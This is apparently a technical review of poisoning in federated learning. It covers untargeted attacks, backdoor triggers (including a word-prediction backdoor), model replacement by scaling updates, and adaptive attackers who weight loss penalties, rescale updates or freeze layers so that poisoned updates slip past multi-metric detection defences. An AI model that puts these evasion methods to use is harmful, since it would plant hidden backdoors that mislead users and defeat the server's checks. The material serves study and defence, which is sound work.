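# Federated learning under poisoning: adaptive adversaries and defences that combine several measures

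## Federated training and how poisoning is measured

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A central server sends the current model to the participants, known as clients. Each client trains the model on its own data, and the server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos and typed text on a phone make good training data but are often too private to copy to a data centre.

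The same arrangement stops the server from checking what a client trained on. An attacker who controls a client can therefore poison the shared model by returning a model that was trained on mislabelled data or altered by hand, which the server averages in with the rest. Untargeted poisoning lowers the shared model's accuracy in general. A backdoor makes the model give an output the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image, but leaves it working normally otherwise. Many defences compute a number from each returned model and look for values that stand out, but an attacker who knows which number the server computes can train a poisoned model to score normally on it. Some newer defences check several numbers at once, in the hope that no attacker can keep all of them normal and still do damage.

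Federated learning is in everyday use. Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that one run for a Japanese model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round and 8.5 million different devices in all. Apple built its own system for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. Google has since moved Gboard training to a new design, in which phones upload encrypted training data and the training runs on protected server hardware that the operator cannot see inside. Research on poisoning developed around the older design, in which the clients do the training, and the rest of this section describes that design.

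### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server selects n clients and sends them the current global model, G.
2. Each client starts from an exact copy of G and trains it on its own data for a set number of passes. The result is its local model, L.
3. The client subtracts the global model from its local model and returns the difference, its update: U = L − G.
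4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model.

The last step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. With equal weights, the new global model after round r is

$$G^{r+1} = G^r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^r$$

Some versions multiply the average by a global learning rate. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, set that rate to 1, which gives the formula above. Their main experiments use ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, so each update is a list of about eleven million numbers, one for each parameter.

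Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by training two models on separate samples of 600 images. The average was bad when the models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg therefore starts every client from the same parameters in each round.

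A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model has two parameters, the server sends out (1.0, 2.0), and three clients return the following:

| Client | Local model | Update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1.2, 1.9) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| B | (1.4, 2.1) | (0.4, 0.1) |
| C | (0.7, 2.3) | (−0.3, 0.3) |

The updates sum to (0.3, 0.3), their average is (0.1, 0.1), and the new global model is (1.1, 2.1). Without client C, it would have been (1.3, 2.0). C's update moved the first parameter in the opposite direction from the other two, but the server cannot tell from these numbers whether C is malicious or just has unusual data.

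In the original FedAvg, a client's weight was its share of all the training examples. This is sensible when clients are honest, but the server relies on each client to report how much data it holds. Suppose A and B report 1,000 examples each and C reports 8,000. The weights become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted average of their updates is (−0.18, 0.24), and the new global model is (0.82, 2.24), most of the way to C's local model. Krauß and Dmitrienko use equal weights so that clients can't gain influence by overstating their data, but this gives an honest client with a lot of data less weight than it should have. Equal weights also don't stop a client from multiplying its update before sending it.

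How much honest updates differ depends on the clients' data. The data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if they are split as though one large dataset had been dealt out to the clients at random. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's basic setting, for example, every client holds 2,560 images, 256 from each of ten classes. With non-IID data, a client may hold far more of some classes than of others, clients may differ from one another, or both. Real clients' data are usually non-IID, since one person's typing does not represent everyone's. Honest updates then differ more, which makes a poisoned one harder to spot.

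### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

Krauß and Dmitrienko assume a strong attacker that takes over whole client devices. It can change their data, their training procedure and the parameters they send back, and it can add computing power. It also knows the server's code, including the defence. Because it has the captured clients' clean data, it can first train an unpoisoned model to see what normal values look like. It does not control the server or the remaining clients.

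Other studies classify attackers differently. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker can only tamper with the data on a device, from model poisoning, where the attacker breaks into the device and rewrites its updates. Model poisoning lets the attacker send any update, but it requires far more access. Studies also differ on whether the attacker can read the honest clients' updates. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker can in most of its tests, which favours the attacker.

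The server has the global model and every client's update, but none of the training data. It usually has no clean test set either, so it cannot test each local model and reject the bad ones. The clients have to trust the server, because anyone who has a local model can infer things about the data it was trained on. Google's older system for Gboard used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that limits what the server can learn from individual uploads. Defences that inspect updates one by one need the information that such a protocol hides.

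Most defences also rely on the majority assumption, which is that more than half of the clients in every round are benign. Without it, a server that looks for outliers cannot tell which group is honest. With 20 clients in a round, the assumption allows at most nine malicious ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 defences, 16 of which assume a limit on the number of malicious clients. The exception, FLTrust, relies instead on a small clean dataset at the server. Some limits are stricter than the majority assumption. Bulyan, for example, needs at least 4f + 3 clients to cope with f malicious ones, so it tolerates at most four in a round of 20.

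The assumption has to hold in every round, which is stricter than requiring an honest majority overall. If 40 of a federation's 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 20 clients at random each round, at least half of those drawn will be malicious in about 22% of rounds.

Attackers this strong may be rare in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker would need 250 million devices to control a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations. For federations of consumer devices, they consider up to 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. At 0.01%, a round of 6,500 phones would contain fewer than one malicious phone on average. In federations of banks or hospitals, which have at most about a hundred members, they expect contracts and professionally maintained software to keep model poisoning unlikely. Their argument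 covers untargeted poisoning, not backdoors. Still, it suggests that the usual experiments, with for example nine malicious clients out of twenty, are stress tests, and that a defence that fails them might work well against the attackers a keyboard app is likely to face.

### Three families of defence

Krauß and Dmitrienko sort defences into three families. Influence reduction limits how much any single update can change the global model, for instance by shrinking large updates or adding random noise. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median of each parameter. Detection and filtering tries to identify poisoned updates and drops them before the server averages the rest.

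The first two families alter honest contributions along with poisoned ones, so they tend to reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Filtering avoids this loss if it picks out the right clients.

### Measuring an attack and a defence

Two measures describe the size of an attack. The poisoned-data rate (PDR) is the share of a malicious client's training samples that are poisoned. The poisoned-model rate (PMR) is the share of the local models in a round that come from malicious clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko's basic setting has a PDR of 0.1 (256 of a client's 2,560 images) and a PMR of 0.45 (nine of twenty clients).

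Two more describe the global model that results. Main-task accuracy (MA) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Backdoor accuracy (BA) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output:

$$MA = \frac{\text{ordinary test inputs classified correctly}}{\text{all ordinary test inputs}} \qquad BA = \frac{\text{triggered inputs given the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

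Main-task accuracy (MA) and backdoor accuracy (BA) correspond closely to what Zhang and colleagues call accuracy and attack success rate. An untargeted attacker tries to lower MA, while a backdoor attacker wants high BA with MA unchanged, so that nobody notices the attack. A clean model rarely has a BA of exactly zero, since it will misclassify a few triggered images as the attacker's class by accident. Krauß and Dmitrienko count a backdoor as successful when the global model's BA exceeds 60%, but this threshold is a convention, and a model with a BA of 55% is still unsafe.

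Evaluations of filtering defences also measure how accurately the defence separates poisoned client updates from benign ones. The false-positive rate is the share of benign updates that the defence discards, and the false-negative rate is the share of poisoned updates that it accepts.

Krauß and Dmitrienko mostly use "false positive" and "false negative" the other way round from this report. For one simple clustering defence, they report a false-positive rate of 100%, a false-negative rate of 81% and a detection accuracy of 10%. With nine poisoned and eleven benign models, these figures are consistent only if the defence accepted all nine poisoned models and discarded nine of the eleven benign ones, making two correct decisions out of twenty.

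Papers on backdoor defences often lead with BA, and a low BA can hide a good deal. One of Krauß and Dmitrienko's experiments shows how. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with nine malicious clients out of twenty and non-IID data. The attacker poisoned 30% of its samples and scaled its updates. Each row gives the global model's scores:

| Global model | MA (%) | BA (%) |
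| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the round | 62.99 | 1.93 |
| After averaging the benign updates only | 65.92 | 1.40 |
| After averaging all updates, no defence | 64.02 | 63.66 |
| After Krum | 49.88 | 5.27 |
| After FLTrust | 63.56 | 8.40 |

Judged by BA, Krum and FLTrust both stopped the attack. But Krum, which keeps one local model and discards the other nineteen, left the global model 13 points less accurate than before the round. FLTrust, which weights each update by how well it agrees with one the server trains on its own clean data, avoided that damage but let the model learn little. MA rose by 0.6 points, compared with 2.9 from the benign updates alone. These results come from a single round, so small differences in MA may be noise, but they are consistent with the weights FLTrust gave the updates, which were all 0.025 or less. In another test, against an attack adapted to FLTrust, BA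 again stayed low, but FLTrust gave seven of the eleven benign clients a weight of zero and gave the malicious updates higher weights than the benign ones. A server that ignored every client would have had a BA of 1.93%, lower than with either defence in the table, but its model would never have learned anything.

BA can also be low because the attack was weak. With no defence, the backdoor in the basic setting reached a BA of only 42.94%, and a different backdoor, built on rare images of one airline's planes, reached 6.63%. A BA of 5% under a defence against the second backdoor is therefore very weak evidence that the defence works. Both BA and MA are best compared with their values under the same attack without a defence and in a round with only benign clients. A count of the honest clients that the defence excluded is also useful.

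The choice of dataset and attack also affects how well a defence appears to work. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on federated defences and found that around 30% tested only on MNIST, where poisoning does little harm even without a defence, and that 40% used only simple attacks.

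## Attacks that degrade the model and attacks that plant a backdoor

An attacker can pursue either goal, untargeted damage or a backdoor, by poisoning the training data or by changing the parameters directly. To cause untargeted damage, the attacker can give every training image a random label, or reverse the sign of every parameter, which requires no poisoned data. Most backdoors start with poisoned data because the model has to learn the link between the trigger and the output the attacker wants. An attacker who controls the whole client can then alter the parameters as well.

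Different attacks change the update in different ways. A server can look at the update's length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), its direction, its sign pattern (which parameters rose and which fell) and its most extreme changes. For example, the update (3, −4) has length 5, one rising and one falling parameter, and a largest change of size 4.

### Untargeted attacks

Krauß and Dmitrienko ran three simple untargeted attacks in their basic setting, which used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and twenty clients, nine of them malicious. Without an attack, averaging the eleven benign updates gave an MA of 63.57%.

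Random label flipping lowered accuracy to 57.03%. The malicious clients train on labels unrelated to the images, which partly undoes what the model has learned. Because the training itself is normal, their updates need not contain extreme values, so the attack should show mainly in the direction of the updates.

Sign flipping was far more destructive. The malicious client trains a benign model and then multiplies every parameter by −1. Since all honest local models lie close to the global model G, eleven clients return roughly G and nine return roughly −G, and the average is

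$$\frac{11G - 9G}{20} = 0.1\,G$$

Every parameter shrinks to about a tenth of its value. MA fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The attack is also very easy to spot, because the malicious update is about −2G, twice as long as the entire model, and it lowers every positive parameter and raises every negative one. An attacker could instead flip the sign of the update and keep its length normal, but this would do much less harm. If the honest updates were all alike, the average would be a tenth of an honest update, so training would slow down but not collapse.

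Adding random noise to the parameters barely worked. The noised local models had an average MA of only 46.65%, compared with 57.58% for the benign ones, yet the global model still reached 63.07%. Independent noise mostly cancels in the average. If nine of 20 clients each add noise with standard deviation σ to a parameter, the noise in the global model has a standard deviation of √9·σ/20, or 0.15σ. The noise still makes each noisy update longer and turns it in a random direction, so the attack leaves a visible trace while doing very little damage. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021) reports that randomly generated local models also fail against robust aggregation rules.

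If the nine clients coordinate and all shift the parameter by σ in the same direction, the average moves by 9σ/20, or 0.45σ, three times as much as without coordination. The shifts also add up from round to round if the attacker keeps the direction fixed. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) used this principle to show that a few clients could disrupt training or plant a backdoor by making small, directed changes to many parameters. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to make large changes to at least some parameters. The attack defeated the defences of the time, and the attacker did not need complete knowledge of the honest clients.

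Suppose σ is the spread of the honest updates in each parameter. An honest update typically differs from the honest average by about σ per parameter, so a malicious update shifted by the same amount is no farther from the average than an honest one. Its length and extreme values can also look normal. The attack may still be detectable because the malicious updates resemble one another unusually closely. If the attacker lowers every parameter, the balance of positive and negative signs in the updates will also be lopsided.

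*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats the choice of direction as an optimisation problem. The attacker works out which way the global model would move without an attack, then looks for local models that push the aggregate as far as possible the other way. The attack raised error rates under four aggregation rules that their designers had considered robust. Defences adapted from work on data poisoning helped only in some cases. A defence could also check the signs of clients' parameter changes, since parameters that rise for most honest clients will tend to fall for the malicious ones.

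### Backdoor triggers

The simplest trigger is a patch of pixels. Krauß and Dmitrienko used a square in the upper left corner, a sixteenth as wide as the image, and took its colour from a real image so that it would not be too unusual. The attacker adds the square to some training images and relabels them as the target class. A pixel trigger works on any image, but someone has to add it to the image when the model is in use.

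A clean-label attack adds the same square only to images that already belong to the target class. Every label is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. The model learns the trigger less easily because it can recognise these images without the trigger. BA was only 11.85% at a PDR of 0.1, so Krauß and Dmitrienko raised the PDR to 0.5. The attack was visible in the update's length and in the angle between the local and global models.

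A semantic trigger is a feature already present in the input, so the input needs no editing. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, made an image classifier label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. They also made a word-prediction model suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Ordinary users can set off such a backdoor without knowing it exists. When Krauß and Dmitrienko tested the striped-wall backdoor, the backdoor's trace was in the largest parameter change.

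An edge-case backdoor uses inputs that honest clients rarely or never hold, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, so honest training does little to correct the model on them. A blended trigger spreads a noise pattern over the whole image, faint enough that a person is unlikely to notice it. A distributed trigger splits a pattern into pieces, and each malicious client trains on one piece. The complete pattern activates the backdoor, but each client's update differs less from an honest one than if that client had trained on the whole pattern.

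Krauß and Dmitrienko also tested a label-flip backdoor, which relabels all images of one class as another and needs no added trigger. The attack is partly untargeted because the model gets worse at the original class. It also causes extreme deviations in the network's last layer.

Their results without a defence are below. The second column is the average BA of the nine malicious local models before the server combined them with the rest.

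| Backdoor | Local BA (%) | Global BA (%) | Global MA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel, PDR 0.1 | 85.13 | 42.94 | 63.81 |
| Pixel, PDR 0.3 | 93.15 | 61.96 | 63.85 |
| Clean-label, PDR 0.5 | 75.49 | 38.92 | 64.20 |
| Semantic | 80.00 | 60.00 | 64.66 |
| Edge-case, PDR 0.3 | 19.28 | 6.63 | 64.52 |
| Label flip | 74.15 | 49.20 | 57.09 |
| Blended, PDR 0.1 | 97.28 | 3.58 | 63.51 |

A backdoor that works well in the local models may not persist after averaging. The blended trigger worked almost perfectly on the malicious clients but nearly disappeared from the global model. By contrast, even the malicious clients hardly learned the edge-case backdoor.

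Only the label flip lowered MA noticeably. In several rows, MA is slightly above the 63.57% reached with benign updates alone, probably because the malicious clients also trained on many correctly labelled images. The length of the update did not reveal the pixel backdoor either.

The results for the semantic backdoor are less precise than they look. Every BA that Krauß and Dmitrienko report for it is a multiple of 20%, which suggests a test set of about five images. All the figures come from a single round of attack on a model that had already trained for 50 benign rounds, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by taking part repeatedly.

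### Model replacement

With 20 equally weighted clients, one update counts for a twentieth of the average. Suppose a lone attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants it to become the next global model. Its update U<sub>A</sub> must satisfy

$$G + \frac{1}{20}\left(U_A + \sum_{i=1}^{19} U_i\right) = X$$

where the other 19 updates are honest. Solving for the attacker's update gives

$$U_A = 20\,(X - G) - \sum_{i=1}^{19} U_i \approx 20\,(X - G)$$

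The approximation holds near the end of training, when honest updates point in different directions and largely cancel. The attacker therefore trains the model X and multiplies the resulting update by 20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

If the global model is (1.0, 2.0) and the attacker's backdoored model is (1.1, 1.8), the difference is (0.1, −0.2). Sending that difference unchanged would move the global model by only (0.005, −0.01), so the attacker multiplies it by 20 and sends (2, −4). If the honest updates sum to (0.2, 0.1), the new global model is (1.11, 1.805), very close to the attacker's.

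In this example, scaling the update increases its length from 0.22 to 4.47 and its largest change twentyfold. The update's direction and sign pattern stay the same, because multiplying by a positive number does not affect them, but the angle between the local and global models grows from about 5 degrees to 97. A lone attacker is therefore conspicuous by several measures at once, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

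Several attackers can split the enlarged update between them, and *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that they do so evenly. With nine attackers out of twenty, each needs to enlarge its update only about 2.2 times. Krauß and Dmitrienko went further and scaled the malicious updates to the average length of benign ones. BA still rose from 42.94% to 51.15% at a PDR of 0.1, and from 61.96% to 75.81% at a PDR of 0.3.

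In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, each client's update had a weight of about one hundredth in the combined update, so the attacker scaled its own up a hundredfold. One malicious client in one round raised BA to almost 100% without affecting MA, while poisoned data alone failed to plant the backdoor. When the attack on the image classifier was repeated over many rounds, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data. For word prediction, eight malicious clients out of about 80,000 were enough for a BA of 50%. The paper is inconsistent about how many clients data poisoning would need to match this. It gives 400 in the introduction and 2.5% (about 2,000) in the results, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

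The attacker can also settle for less than full replacement. In the word-prediction test, smaller enlargements kept the update shorter, and BA stayed high. A backdoor also needs a shorter update when a common word follows a rare trigger. With an eightyfold enlargement, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised this to 89.5, and replacing "is" with "tastes" lowered it to 26.7.

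*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than gradual poisoning over many rounds. The server decides which clients take part, so a lone attacker cannot count on being selected for a late round.

### Projected attacks

A server can stop simple model replacement by rejecting or shrinking long updates. A projected attack avoids this by keeping the update within a fixed length M. Whenever training carries the local model too far from the global model, the attacker pulls it back:

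$$U \leftarrow U \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert U \rVert}\right)$$

With a length limit of M = 2, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, is scaled down to (1.2, 1.6). Training continues from the shortened update, so the attacker gets a backdoor that works reasonably well within the limit. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* combines a length limit with enlargement. To enlarge its update twentyfold and stay within a length of 5, the attacker must train an update no longer than 0.25.

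The limit can cost the attacker a good deal. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, ran repeated attacks on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with non-IID data. Without a defence, they measured the following BA:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | EMNIST (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model replacement | 64.80 | 96.00 |
| Distributed trigger | 90.44 | 94.13 |
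| Projected | 14.44 | 10.00 |
| Projected, with edge-case data | 55.10 | 96.00 |

The plain projected attack was weak even without a defence. It became effective with edge-case data, presumably because honest updates did little to counteract it. The much weaker edge-case result from Krauß and Dmitrienko came from one round with a different network. The distributed attack is not directly comparable with the other rows either, because 40% of the clients in each round were malicious.

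Malicious updates can still stand out on other measures when the attacker limits their length. Huang and colleagues recorded which of three distances contributed most to their anomaly score in each round. Euclidean distance, the ordinary length used so far, never contributed most under either projected attack. Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes, helped to expose both attacks, along with the angle. It can separate updates of equal Euclidean length. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a Euclidean length of 2, but their Manhattan lengths are 2 and 4. Manhattan distance played no role under model replacement, because the enlarged updates already stood out in Euclidean length and angle.

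### How long backdoors last

Once the attacker leaves, honest clients keep training the model and may overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that BA gradually declined after a single attack, at a rate that depended on the backdoor. The striped-wall trigger lasted longer than green cars, which they thought were closer to the honest clients' data. Even a poor word-prediction backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted very early in a run of 10,000 rounds, when honest updates were still large and pointed the same way, faded quickly, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

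Newer attacks are designed to persist. *SPA* (2025) ties the backdoor to features the model already uses, so that honest training conflicts with it less. Three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. Without a defence, BA stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards, essentially until the experiment ended. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds on non-IID CIFAR-10, with a filtering and noise defence in place throughout. Its own backdoor remained strong, while two older ones, BadNets and Neurotoxin, faded.

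Both results come from papers that introduce the attack they test, so they show what a well-designed backdoor can do under conditions its designers chose. Simpler backdoors still commonly fade, but fading can stop before the backdoor is gone. *STAIN-FL* (2026) tested triggers that depend on context and found that honest training alone did not remove some backdoors, which settled at a steady level and kept working. How long a backdoor appears to last therefore depends partly on how low the BA must fall before a study counts it as gone.

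A defence's occasional mistakes do more harm when a backdoor persists, because a single miss may be enough to plant one that lasts for hundreds of rounds. If a filter has a 1% chance of missing a lone attacker in any round, independently of other rounds, an attacker that takes part in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

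## Adversaries that adapt to several detection measures at once

A projected attack limits the length of an update but does not control the other measures a server might compute. An attacker who knows those measures can train the model to score normally on them while it learns the backdoor.

### One penalty in the training loss

Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which is large when the model's outputs are wrong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker a loss with two parts:

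$$\text{Loss} = \alpha \cdot \text{Loss}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{Loss}_{\text{penalty}}$$

The task loss covers both ordinary accuracy and the backdoor, because the attacker trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned samples. The penalty grows as the model becomes more abnormal by the defence's measures. The attacker weights the task loss against the penalty by choosing α, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the attacker ignores the defence, and near 0 it gets a model that looks normal but has learned little. The attacker has to know how the defence works to write the penalty. Security researchers usually assume the attacker knows this, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn how it works.

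For the image classifier, the attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker starts from the global model, like any other client.
2. It puts 20 backdoor images into each batch of 64.
3. It trains on the combined loss for up to six passes over the data, where honest clients make two. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, starts at half the honest rate and falls tenfold every two passes, so the model stays close to the global one.
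4. It stops early if the model has learned the backdoor well enough.
5. It multiplies the finished update so that the backdoor survives averaging.

In the constrain-and-scale attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker trains the malicious model with a penalty on the property that the server checks. They tested it against a server that checks the angle between each local model and the global model, so the penalty was one minus the cosine of that angle. On the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor, the attack reached higher backdoor accuracy than an attack without the penalty, while keeping the angle small.

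In the train-and-scale attack, the attacker trains the backdoor without the penalty and then multiplies the update by S divided by its current length, where S is the greatest length the server accepts. If the update has length 0.5 and the limit is 5, the factor is 10. This attack did better than the version with the penalty against servers that check only length. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that training without the penalty makes the largest changes in the parameters that matter most for the backdoor. With five malicious clients out of 100, the attack gave a BA of 50% while each update stayed within the normal range of lengths.

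An attacker can estimate the server's limit on update length even if the server keeps it secret. One way is to send longer and longer updates from a captured client until the server bans it. A less conspicuous way is to train several models on difficult but honest data and measure the length of their updates. This works because the server can't set its limit much below the longest honest updates without rejecting many honest clients. In the word-prediction task, only 5% of honest updates were longer than a limit estimated this way.

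### Several penalties on different scales

Against a defence with several measures, the obvious extension is to add up one penalty for each. Krauß and Dmitrienko point out that this works only if the penalties are of similar size. In their example, the task loss is 10 and the two penalties are 1 and 0.0001. To make it concrete, let the penalty of 1 be for the update's length and the penalty of 0.0001 be for the variance of the model's parameters. With α = 0.3, the value they use in their experiments, the total is

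$$0.3 \cdot 10 + 0.7 \cdot (1 + 0.0001) = 3.70007$$

The variance penalty contributes 0.00007. Removing it would lower the total by only about 0.002%, so it has almost no effect on training. But a model with such a small penalty can still look abnormal. If the variances of honest models typically differ by 0.00001, a gap of 0.0001 is ten times the usual variation, and the server will easily detect it.

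Changing α doesn't solve the problem, because it raises or lowers both penalties together. At α = 0.00001, the variance penalty would weigh as much as the task loss, but the length penalty would weigh 10,000 times as much as either.

Krauß and Dmitrienko therefore define a strong adaptive adversary, which multiplies each penalty by its own factor λ:

$$\text{Loss} = \alpha \cdot \text{Loss}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)(\lambda_1 \cdot \text{Loss}_1 + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{Loss}_2 + \cdots)$$

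The attacker sets the factors once so that every penalty starts out as large as the largest loss. In the example, that means raising both penalties to 10:

| Part of the loss | Value | Contribution without λ | λ | Contribution with λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | 10 | 3 | none | 3 |
| Length penalty | 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Variance penalty | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 100,000 | 7 |
| Total | | 3.70007 | | 17 |

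Halving either penalty now lowers the total by 3.5. The penalties may still fall at different speeds, because their speed also depends on how easily training can change each measure.

Each added penalty also shrinks the task's share of the total loss. With α = 0.3, that share starts at 30% with one scaled penalty, 18% with two and 7% with six. An attacker facing six measures would have to raise α to 0.72 to restore the 30%. Krauß and Dmitrienko tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and settled on 0.3. At lower values, training made the model look normal but failed to teach it the backdoor, and its ordinary accuracy suffered too. At higher values, the model stood out more.

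Krauß and Dmitrienko also tried simpler and more elaborate ways of setting the factors, but give no figures for the results. Leaving every λ at 1 failed for the reason the example shows. Scaling the penalties to the task loss instead of the largest loss also did worse. The two rules give the same factors in the example, where the task loss is the largest, but they can differ a lot. If the task loss were 2 and the penalties 20 and 0.01, scaling to the largest loss would leave the task with 2% of the total, compared with 18% when scaling to the task loss. They attribute the result to servers rarely having the test data to check MA, which lets the attacker give accuracy less weight. This explanation is incomplete, since the task loss also contains the backdoor.

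Recalculating the factors during training did worse than setting them once. Suppose the length penalty has fallen from 1 to 0.01 while the largest loss is still 10. With the original factor, the penalty contributes only 0.07, so training can focus on whatever still looks abnormal. A recalculated factor of 1,000 would raise the contribution back to 7, and training would keep adjusting a measure that already looks normal.

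### Changing parameters directly

The strong adaptive adversary can also control some measures without a penalty by holding part of the model at benign values, which Krauß and Dmitrienko call fixation. For example, it can train an honest model on the client's clean data, copy that model's last layer into a fresh local model, freeze that layer, and train the backdoor into the others. A defence that inspects only the last layer will then find only honestly trained parameters.

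Freezing the last layer cost the attacker almost nothing. Without a defence, the global model's BA in the basic setting was:

| Attack | All layers trained (%) | Last layer frozen (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDR 0.1 | 42.94 | 42.22 |
| PDR 0.1, rescaled updates | 51.15 | 50.44 |
| PDR 0.3 | 61.96 | 63.54 |

The earlier layers can presumably learn to turn a triggered image into features that the frozen layer already assigns to the target class. Fixation hides only the frozen layer, so a server that checks every layer may still find the changes in the others.

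The adversary can also rescale its updates to the average benign length. Krauß and Dmitrienko add a little random noise to each target length, because malicious clients would be exposed if their updates all had exactly the same length. Train-and-scale instead uses the largest length the defence accepts, which gives the attacker more influence but leaves less room for error.

An attacker who has used a penalty to make the angle between the local and global models look normal may undo this by rescaling afterwards, because rescaling changes that angle.

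### The adversarial dilemma

A defence can be useful if it forces the attacker to choose between an effective attack and an inconspicuous one, even if it does not make poisoning impossible. This trade-off is known as the adversarial dilemma.

Poisoning attacks designed to avoid detection predate their use in federated learning. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) studied attackers who add poisoned data points to a training set to make a model rely on the wrong input features. An existing attack sought only maximum damage and pushed its points to the edge of the permitted range, where a simple outlier detector could find them. Points placed well inside the normal data were hard to detect but did little harm. Frederickson and colleagues subtracted a weighted penalty for detectability from the attacker's objective,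 so that the attacker could trade some damage for lower detectability.

Some of Krauß and Dmitrienko's results show what adapting to a single measure costs in federated learning. All are for the pixel backdoor at a PDR of 0.1 with no defence in place:

| Client data | Adaptation | Global MA (%) | Global BA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IID | None | 63.81 | 42.94 |
| IID | Benign length, by penalty | 49.18 | 83.74 |
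| Non-IID | None | 65.48 | 43.96 |
| Non-IID | Benign angle, by penalty | 66.70 | 23.35 |
| Non-IID | Benign angle, then rescaling | 60.38 | 55.28 |

Matching the benign angle nearly halved BA. Rescaling raised BA above its original level but lowered MA by six points. Matching the benign length almost doubled BA but lowered MA by nearly 15 points, a drop that users of the model could well notice. Adapting can therefore lower MA instead of weakening the backdoor, and a table that reported only BA would omit this drawback of the length-adapted attack.

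The attacker faces a similar choice when setting the learning rate. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, a low rate kept the attacker's model close to the global one, but backdoor accuracy dropped after the attack before rising again. A higher rate avoids the drop but may make the model easier to detect.

These results show that the attacker's goals conflict, but a poisoned model may still satisfy both, even if an attack fails to find one. Suppose a model has two parameters, honest updates have length 5, and the backdoor works if the first parameter rises by at least 3. Training without a length limit produces the update (6, 8), which has length 10. Shrinking it to (3, 4) makes its length normal but weakens the backdoor, so the goals conflict, yet the backdoor still works. If the backdoor needed a rise of 6, no update of normal length would work, because any update with that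 rise has length at least 6. With the original threshold of 3, an attack whose training arrived at (2, 4.6), which has length about 5, would fail even though (3, 4) would have worked.

To evade several detection measures at once, an attacker needs parameter settings that carry the backdoor and look normal on every measure. ResNet-18 has millions of parameters, so even a few hundred measures leave the attacker a great deal of freedom. Such settings therefore plausibly exist, but possibly none of the settings that look normal carry the backdoor. Ruling them out for a real network would take a proof about every possible parameter setting.

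Attack experiments, by contrast, test particular search methods, and a search can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Frederickson and colleagues considered two penalties for the same kind of attack. One set a hard limit on the distance from a poisoned point to the nearest clean one. The other used the distance to the k-th nearest clean point, but the k-th nearest point kept changing abruptly as the poisoned point moved, and the search often got stuck. They left this second penalty out of their experiments.

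A weighted sum of losses can also miss a good compromise. Imagine that the attacker can reach only three models:

| Model | Task loss | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

If the attack succeeds whenever both losses are below 7, only C works. But an attacker who minimises the weighted sum will never choose C, because C's sum is 6 for every α and either A or B always has a sum of 5 or less. The λ factors don't remove this problem, because the result is still a weighted sum.

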